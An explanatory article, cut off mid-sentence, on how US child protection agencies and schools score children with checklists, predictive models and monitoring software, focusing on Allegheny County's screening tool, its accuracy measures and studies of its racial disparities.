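# Algorithmic scoring of children by child protection agencies and schools

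## How agencies and schools come to score children, and how a score is judged

Algorithmic scoring of children is the use of software to estimate how likely a child is to suffer harm, to do harm or to fail at school. In the United States, child protection agencies (the state and county offices that investigate suspected abuse and neglect) use statistical models fitted to old case records to rank the children reported to them. Schools use software that scans what students type on school accounts and devices and flags possible signs of suicide or violence. Some also run models on school records to identify students likely to drop out. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the best-known child protection model in 2016 to score calls to its hotline.

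Officials generally describe this software as advice to a person who then decides, but the advice affects which families an investigator visits and which students a counselor or police officer questions. The software can fail to flag a child in danger, who then stays in danger, or flag the wrong child, which puts the family or student through an intervention that can itself do harm.

### From the hotline call to foster care

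A child protection case begins with a referral, a report to the agency that someone may be abusing or neglecting a child. Anyone can call the hotline, and state laws require teachers, doctors and certain other professionals to report suspected maltreatment. An intake worker writes down the allegation, checks the agency's records on the family and, often with a supervisor, decides whether to send the referral for investigation ("screen it in") or close it without one ("screen it out"). Workers screen out calls that contain no allegation of abuse or neglect, give too little information to act on, or belong with another agency.

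An investigator then visits the family and decides whether the evidence supports the allegation. If it does, the agency "substantiates" the report and records the child as a victim. Many agencies also have a softer track, called alternative response, in which a worker assesses what the family needs and refers the parents to services if they agree. On this track, the agency does not decide whether abuse took place, and it cannot remove the child unless it first moves the case to an investigation.

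After an investigation, the caseworker and a supervisor can close the case, offer services such as parenting classes or counseling, or seek removal, which means taking the child from home and placing them in foster care. A judge must approve a removal, but in an emergency a caseworker or police officer may take the child first, and a court has to review the decision soon afterwards.

Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a post on a blog critical of the recent push to shrink child protection, summarizes the latest federal figures. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals and screened in 47.1% of them, or about 2.06 million. They recorded 532,228 children as victims, and 296,738 of those received some kind of service. One referral often covers several siblings. The previous year's federal report, *Child Maltreatment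 2023*, estimated that 4.4 million referrals involved about 7.8 million children. Most confirmed maltreatment is neglect. The Child Welfare League of America's *The Nation’s Children* (2026) puts neglect at 65.4% in its breakdown of the 2024 victims, with physical abuse at 15.7% and sexual abuse at 7.7%.

These numbers depend heavily on local rules. Vermont recorded 169.1 referrals per 1,000 children and Hawaii 19.2, partly because Vermont's hotline also handles truancy and delinquency. Maine recorded 15.4 victims per 1,000 children and New Jersey 1.2, but Child Welfare Monitor calls it unlikely that Maine's true rate is more than ten times New Jersey's. Nationally, agencies screened in 57.6% of referrals in 2017 and 47.1% in 2024, and some states attribute their declines to new screening procedures. A model fitted to such records reflects a state's definitions and practices as well as any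 information the records contain about danger to children.

### What the people who decide have to go on

In a 2026 funding notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants*, the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) says that child welfare workers make high-stakes decisions "with limited time, resources, and information", and that professional judgment on its own is prone to error, particularly where staff turnover is high and caseloads are large. Brodsky, a former deputy secretary of Louisiana's child welfare department who now argues for predictive models, writes in *Recognize* (2026) that workers piece together a family's history from old reports, checklists, separate databases and memory, so the decision can vary with the worker or the office. Erin Dalton, who runs Allegheny County's human services department, says "the gut isn't just that good at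 this" in StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*

All of these people want agencies to adopt models, so they have a reason to portray current practice as bad. But opponents of the models do not defend current practice either, and the two sides disagree much more about the remedy. *Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, a 2021 survey by Samant, Horowitz and colleagues for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), quotes the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts on the vague definitions of neglect and "unbridled discretion" that caseworkers bring to families.

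Human screening can miss children in serious danger, as a recent case in Kentucky shows. *Kentucky officials missed chances to help a Louisville girl* (Ladd, 2026) describes an eight-year-old whom first responders found in bed on November 27, 2023, weighing 22 pounds and close to death from neglect. A year earlier, someone had reported to the state that the girl had a history of infections and that nobody was bathing her properly, but the agency screened the report out. *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they're at risk* (Ladd, 2026), the opening article of the same Kentucky Lantern series, finds that the state screens out about half of the reports it receives, and that dozens of children with earlier screened-out reports die or nearly die every year. For scale, a state review panel's annual report covers 72 child deaths and 176 near-deaths in fiscal 2024, according to the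 news site LINK nky.

In December 2025, Kentucky's legislators asked their staff to explain how the state screens claims of child maltreatment. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's report, *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, was adopted in October 2026. State law and regulations limit which claims the agency can accept, with requirements about the child's age, whether workers can locate the child and whether the suspect counts as a caretaker. Workers then enter the allegations in a standardized intake form, which produces a recommended decision. The form is part of a family of tools called Structured Decision Making (SDM). The process allows for consultation before the final decision, and a further step sets how fast the agency must respond.

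The memorandum also discusses three common criticisms of this process: that the screening criteria are narrower than the statute, that the agency does not link repeated reports, and that its neglect screening does not distinguish poverty from neglect. Narrow criteria and unlinked reports lead workers to miss danger. Mistaking poverty for neglect leads the agency to investigate families who need money or housing. A predictive model can help most with unlinked reports, because it is best at combining a family's recorded history. It is much less certain that a model would have helped the girl in Louisville, because it can score only what is in the data, and a child with few agency records may well get a low score.

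Kentucky had adopted a new SDM screening tool to reduce the number of referrals "incorrectly accepted for investigation", according to another Child Welfare Monitor post. Unneeded investigations are also a problem. Nationally, 40.6 of every 1,000 children went through an investigation or alternative response in 2024, down from 47.8 in 2018. In West Virginia the figure was 90.4, or nearly one child in eleven. Nationally, agencies found 15.8% of the children in these cases to be victims. They did not substantiate the allegation for 56.2%, and most of the rest had an alternative response or were children with no allegation of their own, such as siblings.

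An accusation counted in that 56.2% may still be true, because small children cannot describe what happened and adults do not always tell the truth. Research cited by Child Welfare Monitor has found that an unsubstantiated hotline report predicts later reports almost as well as a substantiated one. Not all confirmed cases involve cruelty. According to a United Nations report described by StateScoop, neglect allegations account for more than 75% of removals in the United States, and many of them stem from unstable housing or a lack of food or medical care.

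### Checklists, predictive models and monitoring software

The checklist is the oldest tool in use. A worker answers a fixed set of questions about the family, each answer carries a fixed weight, and the total puts the family in a risk category. In an actuarial checklist, such as California's SDM family risk assessment, the weights come from statistics on past cases. The California assessment includes a question about whether a caregiver has a history of arrests. Other forms, including intake forms like Kentucky's, mainly encode policy. Workers use them to decide whether an allegation meets the agency's criteria, rather than to estimate how likely the child is to come to harm later. Samant and colleagues found SDM tools in 34 states and the District of Columbia in 2021.

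A predictive risk model uses existing records instead of a questionnaire. Its developers use thousands or hundreds of thousands of past cases to fit a formula that links the facts on record at the time to a later event, such as the child's removal from home within two years. When a new referral comes in, the software looks up the family's records and computes a risk score, which in Allegheny County runs from 1 to 20. Some agencies give the model only child protection records, while others add data from courts, jails or behavioral health services. *Predictive Risk Model FAQ*, an advocacy sheet addressed to state governments, says that older hotline and safety assessments rely on new information from the caller or the investigation, while predictive models find patterns in data the agency already has. A family with a long record can therefore score high even when the current allegation is weak.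 Some models reduce this effect by including details of the current call.

Some automated systems in child protection fit neither description. Michigan's Birth Match uses a simple lookup, without statistics, to flag each newborn whose parent has previously lost parental rights. The company Predict-Align-Prevent scores places instead of people. In Richmond, Virginia, its risk factors included being near motels and vacant housing.

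The content-monitoring software that schools buy scans students' current documents, messages, searches or images for words and patterns that may point to self-harm or violence, and alerts school staff or, in some arrangements, the police. It doesn't need a file on the student. It covers every student, including the great majority about whom no adult has ever been worried, which greatly affects how often an alert is right. Schools that predict dropout from grades and attendance, by contrast, use predictive risk models, as the agencies do.

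### How to judge a score

Nobody has a complete record of which children suffered abuse, so developers train predictive models on a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for the harm. Common choices are a child's removal from home and a new referral. *Predictive Risk Model FAQ* explains that the event has to happen often enough for developers to measure it reliably. Deaths and serious injuries are too rare for this, but the FAQ recommends using them afterwards to check whether the scores track real danger.

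Removal is a flawed proxy because it results from the agency's own decisions. Samant and colleagues compare it to arrest, which appears in police records but does not prove a crime. If caseworkers have been quicker to remove children from poor or Black families than other children in the same danger, a model that predicts removal perfectly will reproduce that disparity. Jason Baron, an economist at Duke University who studies these models and regards them favorably, also described a high score in terms of removal rather than abuse. He told StateScoop that it means the child is very likely to be removed two years later.

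A prediction can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a child who is flagged as at risk but does not experience the predicted event, and a false negative is a child who is not flagged but does experience it. These labels can mislead in child protection. If a high score leads to help that prevents a child's removal from home, the child is still counted as a false positive.

The number of false alarms and missed cases depends on the base rate, which is how common the predicted event is among everyone scored. If 100 of a school district's 10,000 students are at risk of suicide, the base rate is 1%. Monitoring software might identify 80 of those 100 students and wrongly flag 10% of the other 9,900.

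| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not at risk | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

The software catches four out of five students at risk, which sounds impressive. But of its 1,070 flags only 80 are right. That share, 7.5%, is the precision. Staff would have to look into about 13 students to find one who is in danger, and they would still miss 20. In general:

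precision = (base rate × share caught) ÷ (base rate × share caught + (1 − base rate) × share wrongly flagged)

Here that is 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.099), or 7.5%. A vendor could also truthfully say that the software classifies 89.9% of students correctly. But software that never flagged anyone would be useless and still classify 99% of students correctly.

Whether 7.5% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If a counselor talks privately with each flagged student, finding 80 children who are thinking of suicide may justify 990 needless conversations. If the police go to each student's home at night, the 990 false alarms are much harder to defend.

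The same software would be far more precise in a group where the event is common. In 2024, agencies confirmed maltreatment for 0.72% of all children in the country, but for 15.8% of those screened in for an investigation or alternative response. A tool with the example's error rates would have a precision of about 5% if it scored every child in the country, and 60% if it scored only the screened-in children. This is a strong statistical reason to score referred families instead of whole populations, and it puts school monitoring software at a disadvantage from the start.

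Most models score children on a scale, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as high. Raising it reduces false positives but adds false negatives. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random child who has the outcome above a random child who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC compares one child from each group, it does not reflect how rare the outcome is. In the school example, the AUC is 0.85. The software flags only the student at risk in 72% of such pairs, and in another 26% it treats both students alike, which counts as half a correct ranking. A developer could accurately report that AUC even though more than nine in ten of the district's alerts would be wrong.

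Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same actual frequency of the outcome in every group. If half of the white children with a score of 18 are later removed, then half of the Black children with that score should be too. This is a reasonable requirement, but it does not make errors equally common in every group. Suppose a model labels children "high" or "low", and in both groups 50% of the children labeled high are later removed, as are 10% of those labeled low. The model is calibrated. It labels 400 of 1,000 children in group A as high, and 200 of 1,000 in group B. Among the children who are never removed, 27% in group A were labeled high (200 of 740), compared with 12% in group B (100 of 820).

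That gap is a disparity, a difference between groups in how often something happens to them, whatever its cause. Better programming cannot remove it, because when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score cannot be calibrated for both and also have equal rates of false positives and false negatives. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same model is fair without either making an arithmetic error. Calibration is also only as good as the proxy. It shows that a score matches the rate of removal, but not whether the removals were justified.

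### How widely agencies use predictive models

In 2021, Samant and colleagues found that agencies in at least 26 states and the District of Columbia had considered predictive tools, and that jurisdictions in at least 11 states were using one. The researchers relied on news reports, public records and a questionnaire to ACLU affiliates, and they left out SDM checklists and Birth Match. Their count, now five years old, was not a full census.

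More recent evidence suggests that few agencies use predictive models. StateScoop reported that representatives of 21 state and local agencies attended an ACF roundtable on the subject in December 2025, and that only four of the states represented had counties using such models. In June 2026, Brodsky listed the users as Allegheny and Northampton counties in Pennsylvania, several counties in Colorado, Los Angeles County, and Idaho, which uses a model statewide. Dalton attributes the slow uptake to agencies' fear that their data is too poor.

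The federal government is now pushing for wider use of predictive risk models. In *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, a March 2026 issue brief, ACF argues that most child welfare offices still depend on manual tools that are slow, open to human error and influence, and have "minimal predictive accuracy". It presents predictive models as more accurate, more consistent and much less work. Beyond the hotline, it lists uses in supervising open investigations, assigning staff and matching children with foster carers. ACF is more guarded about results for children, saying that randomized trials and other studies indicate a "potential" to improve safety, save time and reduce disparities. The case for a national program depends largely on those trials, which come from a few counties.

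Brodsky, an advocate of such models, reports that Los Angeles County's model "has been associated with" a 23% reduction in child deaths and near-deaths and a reduction of about 20% in repeat referrals. She takes the association from a county slide presentation, and it does not establish that the model caused either reduction.

In May 2026, ACF (2026) announced $6 million for pilots and said that the models could both divert low-risk families from the system and bring faster attention to high-risk cases. According to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, ten jurisdictions won about $600,000 each in August: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. The three-year projects were due to start on September 30. Some will score hotline calls,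 while others will deal with foster placements or paperwork. Ohio and Oklahoma had tried and dropped an earlier commercial tool by the time of the ACLU's survey.

The grant rules require each recipient to monitor its model over time, explain how it will set and review risk thresholds, and consider when workers may override a score. They also bar spending on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion, to the extent the law permits, which could discourage agencies from testing how a model's errors differ by race. Linda Spears, who heads the Child Welfare League of America, says in Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) that the tools can be useful but will not fix every cause of poor decisions in a field short of workers. ACF will pay half of certain costs for any state that builds a model, including states that did not win a grant.

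## How Allegheny County's screening tool scores a family

Allegheny County's hotline uses a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built it. Much of the public information about its design comes from the county Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a package of technical reports, evaluations and answers to common questions.

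Screeners were already supposed to look families up in the county's data warehouse, which links records from 21 sources, before making a decision. But they had little guidance on how to use what they found, and the county could not tell whether they had looked, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool. When the developers scored old referrals, they found that screeners had sent 48% of the lowest-risk cases for investigation, and only 1% of those led to removal within two years. Screeners had also closed one in four of the highest-risk cases without an investigation. Half of the highest-risk children whose cases were investigated were in foster care within two years.

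### Which referrals get a score

Pennsylvania law divides referrals into two kinds. Allegations of abuse or severe neglect are "child protective services" referrals, and the county must investigate every one. The rest, mostly allegations of less severe neglect, are "general protective services" referrals, which the county may screen out. The software scores both kinds, but staff use the score only to help decide whether to investigate general protective services referrals, which made up 11,751 of the county's 15,768 referrals in 2017.

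A family gets no score unless at least one person on the referral has something on record beyond basic facts such as age, gender and address. In April 2017, about 10% of referrals did not meet that requirement. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff screened in 23% of the referrals without a score, compared with 31% of those with a low score. Families unknown to the county may well be safer on average, but if a child is in danger and no agency has ever dealt with the family, staff have to decide entirely from what the caller says.

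The tool scores only children whom someone has reported. *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2020) describes the county's separate model for newborns.

### From county records to a probability

When a screener runs the tool, it collects records on everyone named in the referral: the alleged victim, other children, parents, alleged perpetrators and other adults in the home. The first version used child protection history, jail bookings, juvenile probation, public benefits, behavioral health services (treatment for mental illness and addiction) and the poverty rate of the family's ZIP code. The developers turned these data into more than 800 variables, such as the number of referrals in the past 548 days or the share of the past year that a parent spent in jail.

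Version 2, which the county introduced at the end of 2018, dropped the public benefits data and most of the behavioral health data because the county's current records no longer matched the ones the developers had used. It added birth records, including the mother's age and education, whether she was married, whether she smoked before the pregnancy and whether Medicaid paid for the delivery. It also added the current allegation. The developers had originally left that out because they thought the screener could judge the allegation while the score covered the family's history. Screeners asked for it, and the county agreed because including it made the screeners more confident in the score.

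The model predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years if the county screens the referral in, and it uses removal as a proxy for harm. The developers considered more direct measures, but deaths and near-deaths were too rare. In almost five years of data, they found only 21 children who died or nearly died of maltreatment more than 50 days after a referral. Substantiation was not defined in a very meaningful way for the referrals that screeners can close. The first version also predicted whether someone would report a screened-out child again, and the screener saw the higher of the two scores. The county dropped the second prediction in 2018 because new referrals were less closely linked to serious abuse, and because referral is the most racially disproportionate step in the process.

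Critics say that removal only reflects the agency's own decisions. The county answers that a judge orders each removal after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, so the outcome is "reasonably independent" of the agency. This is only partly convincing, because a judge rules on the cases that caseworkers choose to bring. The developers fitted Version 2 to records of children whom the county had investigated, because they wanted to predict removal after a screen-in. They could not tell from those records how many screened-out children a judge would have removed if someone had visited.

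Version 2 computes the probability with logistic regression, which gives each variable a weight, adds up the weighted values for a child and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

total = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

probability of removal = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

Each x is a fact on record and each b is its weight. A weight of 0.7 on a yes-or-no fact, for example, would roughly double the odds of removal for any child to whom it applies. The developers had 451 candidate variables. With so many, ordinary regression tends to put weight on coincidences in the old cases that do not recur in new ones. They therefore used a variant called LASSO, which chooses the weights that minimize

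misfit to past cases + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + …)

The second term is a penalty on the size of the weights. A variable keeps a weight only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. Otherwise, its weight is exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer variables. The developers chose λ by repeatedly fitting the model to nine-tenths of the training records and testing it on the remaining tenth, which left 126 variables. A random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees, did no better on new cases and would have been harder to check for faults.

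### From a probability to a screen

The screener never sees the probability. The developers ranked the probabilities for children referred between 2010 and 2014 and divided them into twenty bands, each containing 5% of them. A child whose probability falls in the top band scores 20, and one in the bottom band scores 1. The score therefore shows where a child ranks relative to children referred more than a decade ago, not the child's probability as a percentage.

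The software scores every child on the referral but displays only the highest score for the household. This increases the share of families with high scores. Scores from 18 to 20 make up 15% of individual records, but in the developers' tests about 24% of referrals included a child with a score in that range and met the age condition for the high-risk rule.

That rule is one of two "protocols" that set a default decision. When either applies, the screener sees a label such as "High-Risk Protocol" and no number. The rules have changed over time:

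| Period | High-risk rule (default: screen in) | Low-risk rule (default: screen out) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to late 2018 | Removal score of 18 or more | None |
| Late 2018 to October 2019 | Score of 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or younger | Score of 10 or less, with all children aged 12 or older |
| Since October 2019 | Score of 18 or more, with a child under 16 | Score of 12 or less, with all children aged 7 or older |

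For all other referrals, the screener sees the score and there is no default.

The most recent rules are in a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). Rittenhouse and colleagues give the same low-risk rule in their article, revised in May 2026, and say the latest version of the model is Version 3, which they date to July 2019. The department's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as in use but gives no version number or thresholds.

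Supervisors can override either default, and the county says they regularly do. A supervisor has to give a written reason to close a high-risk referral. Rittenhouse and colleagues say that screening in a low-risk referral doesn't need a supervisor's approval. Under the first version, the county called the highest-scoring referrals "mandatory" screen-ins, but staff screened in only 61% of them. The county explains that many of these children were older and had allegations that did not seem like abuse or neglect to screeners. Their high scores came from long histories with county services.

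After a report is screened in for investigation, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score, and the courts have no access to it. The county hoped to keep a high score from influencing what an investigator finds. In 2019 it considered showing the score to the managers and supervisors of investigations, but according to its 2024 summary, the restriction still holds. The restriction also protects the model's training data, since a caseworker who saw a high score might be quicker to seek removal and so make the prediction come true. The score still has some influence on removals, because a high score makes an investigation more likely, and children are generally removed only after an investigation.

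### How often the score is right

The developers first reported an AUC of about 0.76 for the version that went live in 2016. However, siblings could be split between the training and test sets, so the test included families whose records had been used to train the model. The corrected figure is 0.70. For Version 2, the developers kept all the children on a referral in the same set, and the AUC was 0.76 overall, 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for all others.

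Among investigated children in Version 2's test data, about 55% of those with the highest score, 20, entered foster care within two years, so almost half were false positives. In the developers' earlier data, about 13% of all investigated children entered foster care within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says on its web page that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", which could lead readers to think it predicts abuse rather than removal from home.

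The protocols cover many more families than the top band does. When the developers tested the high-risk rule of the time, a child entered foster care in fewer than half of the flagged referrals (their report gives both 43% and 47.6%). The rule flagged a little over half of all the referrals that ended in removal. Of the referrals that met the much narrower low-risk rule of 2018, 7.6% ended in removal.

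The model predicts removal better than a simple count of past reports. In the data behind the first version, a rule that flagged every referral in which someone had at least two earlier referrals in the past year would have flagged 21% of referrals. Of those, 15% led to removal within two years, compared with 27% of the same number of referrals with the highest scores.

To find out whether the scores track danger or only the agency's habits, researchers linked the referrals to records from Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Their results, published in 2020, cover 47,305 children. They compared children in the top 5% of scores with those in the bottom half:

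| Hospital or emergency visits, per 100 children | Top 5% of scores | Bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

As a check, the researchers looked at cancer, which a measure of maltreatment should not predict, and found no link with the scores. The injury results are the best evidence that the model reflects more than caseworkers' past decisions, because doctors, not caseworkers, recorded the injuries. But even in the highest-scoring group, about 98 of every 100 children had no recorded visit for an injury from abuse.

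The developers' own hospital check of Version 2 gave less clear results. Children on high-risk referrals had 1.7 times the odds of a later injury visit overall, with the odds 1.9 times as high among children who were not Black and 1.4 times as high among Black children. The score is therefore a weaker guide to injury for Black children. The cancer check also gave mixed results, because high-risk referrals were associated with higher odds of a cancer visit among children who were not Black.

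### The 2023 audit

*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit of the tool's design by researchers working with the ACLU, is based on data the county supplied: the old referrals, the model's weights and three months of live scores from early 2021. The auditors call the model they tested Version 2.1, although by Rittenhouse and colleagues' dates Version 3 was already in use. The auditors argue that choices the developers treated as technical were policy decisions made without public debate. For example, a footnote in the first technical report describes one cutoff for keeping or discarding variables as "rather arbitrary".

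The auditors first examine the practice of giving a whole household the score of its highest-scoring child. They imagine a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 whose scores are 5, 10 and 18 respectively. Someone has called about the five-year-old. Because the oldest child scores 18 and there are children under 16 in the home, the screener sees only the words "High-Risk Protocol", and the default is to investigate. Nothing on the screen shows that the five-year-old's risk score is low.

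This choice affects Black households differently from others. When the auditors gave each child a separate score, similar shares of Black and other children fell into most of the bands. Once they applied the household rule, 33% of Black households came out as high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Black households also scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children, so family size does not explain the gap. The auditors also note that the developers measured accuracy child by child, while screeners receive one result per household. When measured by household, the model sometimes had a lower AUC and more false positives.

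According to the county's documents, the tool scores every child on a referral because staff must assess them all and because which child gets the label "victim" is somewhat arbitrary. That is a good reason to score all three children in the auditors' example, but it doesn't explain why the screener should see only one result.

The auditors also examined the data behind the scores. Black children named as alleged victims were almost three times as likely as white ones to have been on juvenile probation. Someone had a juvenile probation record in 27% of referrals involving Black households, compared with 9% of other referrals. When the auditors refitted the model without any probation data, the AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, and the share of families with a probation record who were labeled high risk fell by more than 10%. Removing the behavioral health data also made little difference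 to the AUC. Yet in pairs of people whose other data were identical, a behavioral health record for the alleged perpetrator raised the score by up to three points. The data come from public agencies, so a parent's visits to a private therapist probably don't appear in them.

Some of the variables are permanent. For example, the model records whether a person has ever been in the county jail, whatever the charge and whether or not it led to a conviction. This variable applied to 65% of Black households and 40% of others. Dropping all such "ever-in" variables again left the AUC at 0.737.

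An AUC describes the whole ranking, so a small change in it could hide a larger one near the cutoff of 18, where the score matters most. Still, the auditors make a strong case that the county could give up its most contested data with little loss of accuracy. Their evidence that this would make the results much more equal is weaker. Among referrals that named five or more people, the tool recommended that 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others be screened in. Removing the permanent variables narrowed the gap only from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6.

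The ACLU says it asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when the audit came out. The county has answered similar criticisms elsewhere. Race is not one of the model's variables, but the county acknowledges that others, such as criminal history, are correlated with race. The model uses past allegations, even unproven ones, because they help to predict removal. The county says that under the first version, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families, but not for the majority.

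In its 2024 summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services defends the tool in more general terms. It emphasizes that people make every decision and cites research in which the tool narrowed racial gaps in screening, which other researchers dispute. It also describes discussion groups in which 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others were mostly negative about such models, and says their concerns appear unjustified. Several of those objections were about values. For instance, participants wanted affected families to have more say and would rather have seen the money go to families, and evidence that the scores are accurate does not address either objection.

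### When the screen showed wrong scores

Some time after launch, the county discovered that the tool had been displaying wrong scores for some referrals. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova trace the problem mainly to database queries that returned zeros in place of a family's real history. To a lesser extent, scores also differed because records changed as cases developed, so a later calculation might treat a different adult as the alleged perpetrator. The county let the researchers study the episode, and they praise its openness about the fault.

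Some of the scores shown to screeners were wrong, which gave researchers a rare natural experiment. They could recompute the correct scores and see whether screeners' decisions followed those or the displayed ones. Screeners were less likely to go along with the tool when the displayed score was wrong, and in particular they tended not to miss children whose risk it had understated. Screeners still had the caller's account and the family's records, and the county reports that their decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. The researchers did find a slight tendency to follow wrong scores when the tool called for a mandatory screen-in, where closing the referral required a supervisor's approval.

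The result is encouraging, but the test was mild. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the fault affected a small fraction of referrals, and the displayed score was generally close to the correct one. The screeners had also worked without the tool until recently, so they were used to deciding for themselves. A new employee who has always worked with a score may be less inclined to question it.

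Screeners may also find it harder now to spot a wrong score. On the referrals where the tool matters most, it now shows a label instead of a number, so a screener cannot tell an 18 from a 20. In interviews described in the county's 2024 summary, screeners did not know which data went into the score or how much each item counted. Some had tried to work it out by rerunning the tool with slightly different information.

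## Whether Allegheny's tool widened or narrowed racial gaps

About half of the referrals to Allegheny County's hotline involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of the county's residents are Black. Before the county began using the tool in August 2016, screeners were also more likely to send these referrals for investigation than referrals involving white children. Studies of the tool's effect on that gap seem to contradict each other. Some find that the tool is more racially unequal than the screeners who use it, while others find that it made the screeners' decisions less unequal.

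Both findings can be true because they rest on different comparisons. The critical studies compare the score alone with the decisions of screeners who had seen it, while the favorable ones compare the county's decisions before and after it adopted the tool. A score that rates Black children higher on average could still narrow the gap in practice, for example by alerting screeners to high-risk white families whose cases they would otherwise have closed.

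### What strict obedience to the score would have done

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the decisions of Allegheny's screeners with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more and nobody else. They used referrals from August 2016 to May 2018 that staff were free to screen out. The software labeled scores of 15 and above "high" at the time, and the policy would have led to about as many investigations as the screeners ordered. It would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The screeners screened in 61.8% of Black children and 52.8% of white children, a gap of 9 points.

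In April 2022, county staff told the researchers that they should have used a different dataset and supplied a new one. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) then reran every calculation in an *Extended Analysis*:

| Share of children screened in | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
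| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

In the new data, the score-only policy would still have produced a larger racial gap than the screeners did, but it would also have investigated more children. It would have investigated about 59% of Black and white children combined, compared with 47% for the screeners, which could explain part of the larger gap. But even the much narrower "mandatory" label of the time applied to 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, and that 11.7-point gap is wider than the one in the screeners' decisions.

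The original paper also reported that the score alone was right more often than the screeners, by 51.0% to 46.5%. In the new data, the screeners were right more often, by 50.4% to 48.4%, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion either way. Their measure was weak in any case. It counted a decision to investigate as right if the child entered foster care within two years or if someone reported the child again within two months. Where the score and the screener disagreed, nobody could observe what would have happened if the screener had followed the score's recommendation.

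Cheng and colleagues' interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors suggest one explanation for the screeners' smaller gap. Those interviewed said they weighed the whole report and allowed for the score's limitations. A post by the research group GroupLens (2022), with the same title as the paper, quotes a worker who said that a prison stay ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The model counts old jail records, which are more common in Black households, so ignoring them would tend to narrow the gap.

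But the screeners may not have been correcting for race. In the 2020 version of their study of the wrong scores, Fogliato and colleagues found that screeners were about as willing to follow the tool for Black children as for white children. In the later version, the researchers attribute the smaller gap to the screeners' use of factors other than the score. If those factors differ less by race than the score does, using them will narrow the gap whether or not the screeners intend it.

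Dalton, the county's human services director, called the comparison a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how the county uses the tool, according to the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022). She is right that the comparison does not measure the tool's effect, but it shows how much the outcome depends on screeners who feel free to disagree with the tool. An agency that copied the model and gave its staff less freedom could get results much closer to the bottom row of the table.

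### What changed after the tool arrived

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), which the county commissioned from two Stanford University researchers, compared referrals from January 2015 to July 2016 with referrals from December 2016 to May 2018. Each period covered more than 30,000 child records. The share of Black children screened in fell from 53.1% to 50.3%, and the share of white children from 43.7% to 42.9%, so the gap shrank from 9.4 percentage points to 7.4. But screen-in rates had already been falling before the county introduced the tool, faster for Black children than for white children, and the decline largely stopped afterwards. Without the tool, the rate for Black children might have fallen further.

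Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also measured how often investigations were accurate, counting one as accurate if the county took further action or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. Accuracy rose from 39.3% to 46.4% for white children, but only from 47.3% to 47.5% for Black children. The increase brought white children nearly level with Black children. Overall, the researchers found no large or consistent differences by race in the tool's effects.

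Their second evaluation compared the same early period with October 2019 to March 2021. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a September 2023 summary, reports that the racial gap shrank by 32% for investigations, by 92% for cases opened for services and by 100% for removals within six months. Only the change in case openings was statistically significant. The later period also includes the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the closing of the removal gap is weak evidence about the tool.

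The largest study is by Rittenhouse and colleagues, who analyzed 79,725 referrals that staff were free to screen out, from January 2010 to September 2019. They count a referral as Black if it names any Black child, and as white if it names at least one white child and no Black child. Before the tool was introduced, the screen-in rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for Black referrals. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points (31%) smaller. Among referrals with similar allegations, family makeup and risk scores, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1 points (48%).

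The calculation subtracts one change from another:

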